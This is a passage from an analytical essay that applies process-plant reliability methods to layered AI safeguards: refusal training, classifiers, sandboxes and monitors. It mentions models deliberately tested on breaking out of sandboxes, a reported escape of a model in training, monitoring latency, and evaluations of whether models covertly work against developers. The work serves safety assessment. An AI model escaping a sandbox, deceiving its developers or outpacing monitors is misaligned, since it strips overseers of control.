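To stay within 0.1 harms a year, β would have to be below about 0.0009, so no more than about one miss in 1,100 could be common to all three safeguards. No measurement of language models suggests a value that low. The corrected calculation is useful mainly for showing how nearly independent the safeguards would have to be for the original claim to hold. It cannot provide β, which would have to be measured on the AI safeguards rather than taken from pumps and valves.

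The strictest position is that developers should not multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards until they have tested the safeguards together. Dung and Mai come close to this when they call for empirical research on which techniques share failure modes. The case for this position is strong for misuse by chatbot users. A developer can send requests through the complete set of safeguards as easily as through one, and the result includes any dependence that those requests trigger, so the developer doesn't need to multiply separate probabilities.

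Joint tests are harder to run for an agent that acts against its instructions. Testers cannot wait for a well-trained model to misbehave 300 times, and telling it to misbehave may not produce the same behaviour. A calculation built from conditional tests may be the best evidence available, as long as the developer states which probabilities came from tests and which are assumptions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation would be a natural place to record the probabilities and where they came from.

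### Remedies from process plants

Process engineers have four remedies for doubtful independence that a developer could try.

Capping the credit at two safeguards, each with an RRF of 10, gave an estimate of ten serious harms a year, which happens to match the corrected example. But if all three safeguards missed the same 4 percent of requests, the capped estimate would still be too low by a factor of four. A cap limits the error only if the safeguards are at least partly independent.

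If refusal training and both classifiers come from one base model, the analyst could count them as a single layer with a PFD of 0.04. The estimate would then be 40 harms a year, which is too high if the classifiers catch some of what refusal training misses. It is still a reasonable starting point, because the developer can earn further credit by measuring how much the classifiers catch. The Google and Writer models show why this rule should not depend on brand names.

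Some layers, such as a network block or a limit on file access, are not trained, so they cannot share a language model's blind spots. During research, OpenAI uses three such barriers, which restrict the model's privileges, isolate its work in a virtual machine and cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. This roughly reproduces the situation the sandbox is meant for, in which a capable model is already trying to escape, but the next model may be better at escaping.

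These barriers can still share a configuration error or an administrator, and the Triton attackers reached even a dedicated safety system. When a model in training escaped to the internet in September, OpenAI responded by adding blocks in two layers that 日本時事新聞 describes as independent of each other. The monitor had flagged the escape quickly, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A monitoring layer would have earned no credit against harm that occurs in less time than that.

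A sandbox also does nothing about a person who reads a dangerous answer. Restricting access is a closer equivalent for misuse. OpenAI offers some of its models' strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology only to specialists it has vetted, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind. A criminal would have to deceive the vetting process as well as the classifier, and a clever prompt that deceives the classifier does not help with vetting.

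Bensalem and colleagues make a related case for checks that use different information. They cite a test of 16 agents in which none scored above 60 percent for safety overall. The agents scored 68.4 percent on content safety but only 30.4 percent on behaviour safety. These results suggest that adding another text filter would miss many failures, though they do not prove that checks on text and checks on actions fail independently.

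Testers can run the later layers on requests that the earlier ones missed. In the corrected example, a quarter of the requests that refusal training misses also get past both classifiers. A test on 11 requests that refusal training missed would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that gets past both classifiers too.

To meet the required PFD of 0.0001, the classifiers may miss only 0.25 percent of the malicious requests that refusal training missed. Showing this with 95 percent confidence requires the classifiers to catch all of about 1,200 such requests, and collecting those means sending the model about 30,000 malicious requests. This takes no fewer requests than testing the complete set of safeguards, but the developer can keep the 1,200 and reuse them when a classifier changes.

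Outside evaluators are starting to ask the same question about agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. The second part concerns how likely monitoring is to work once alignment has failed, which is the probability an analyst needs for those two safeguards. METR, another evaluator, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

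If developers train the later safeguards on such a collection of misses, the safeguards will stop those particular requests, and the test will make them look more independent than they are. A developer would need to set some misses aside for testing only, and keep adding new ones as users find other ways past the safeguards.
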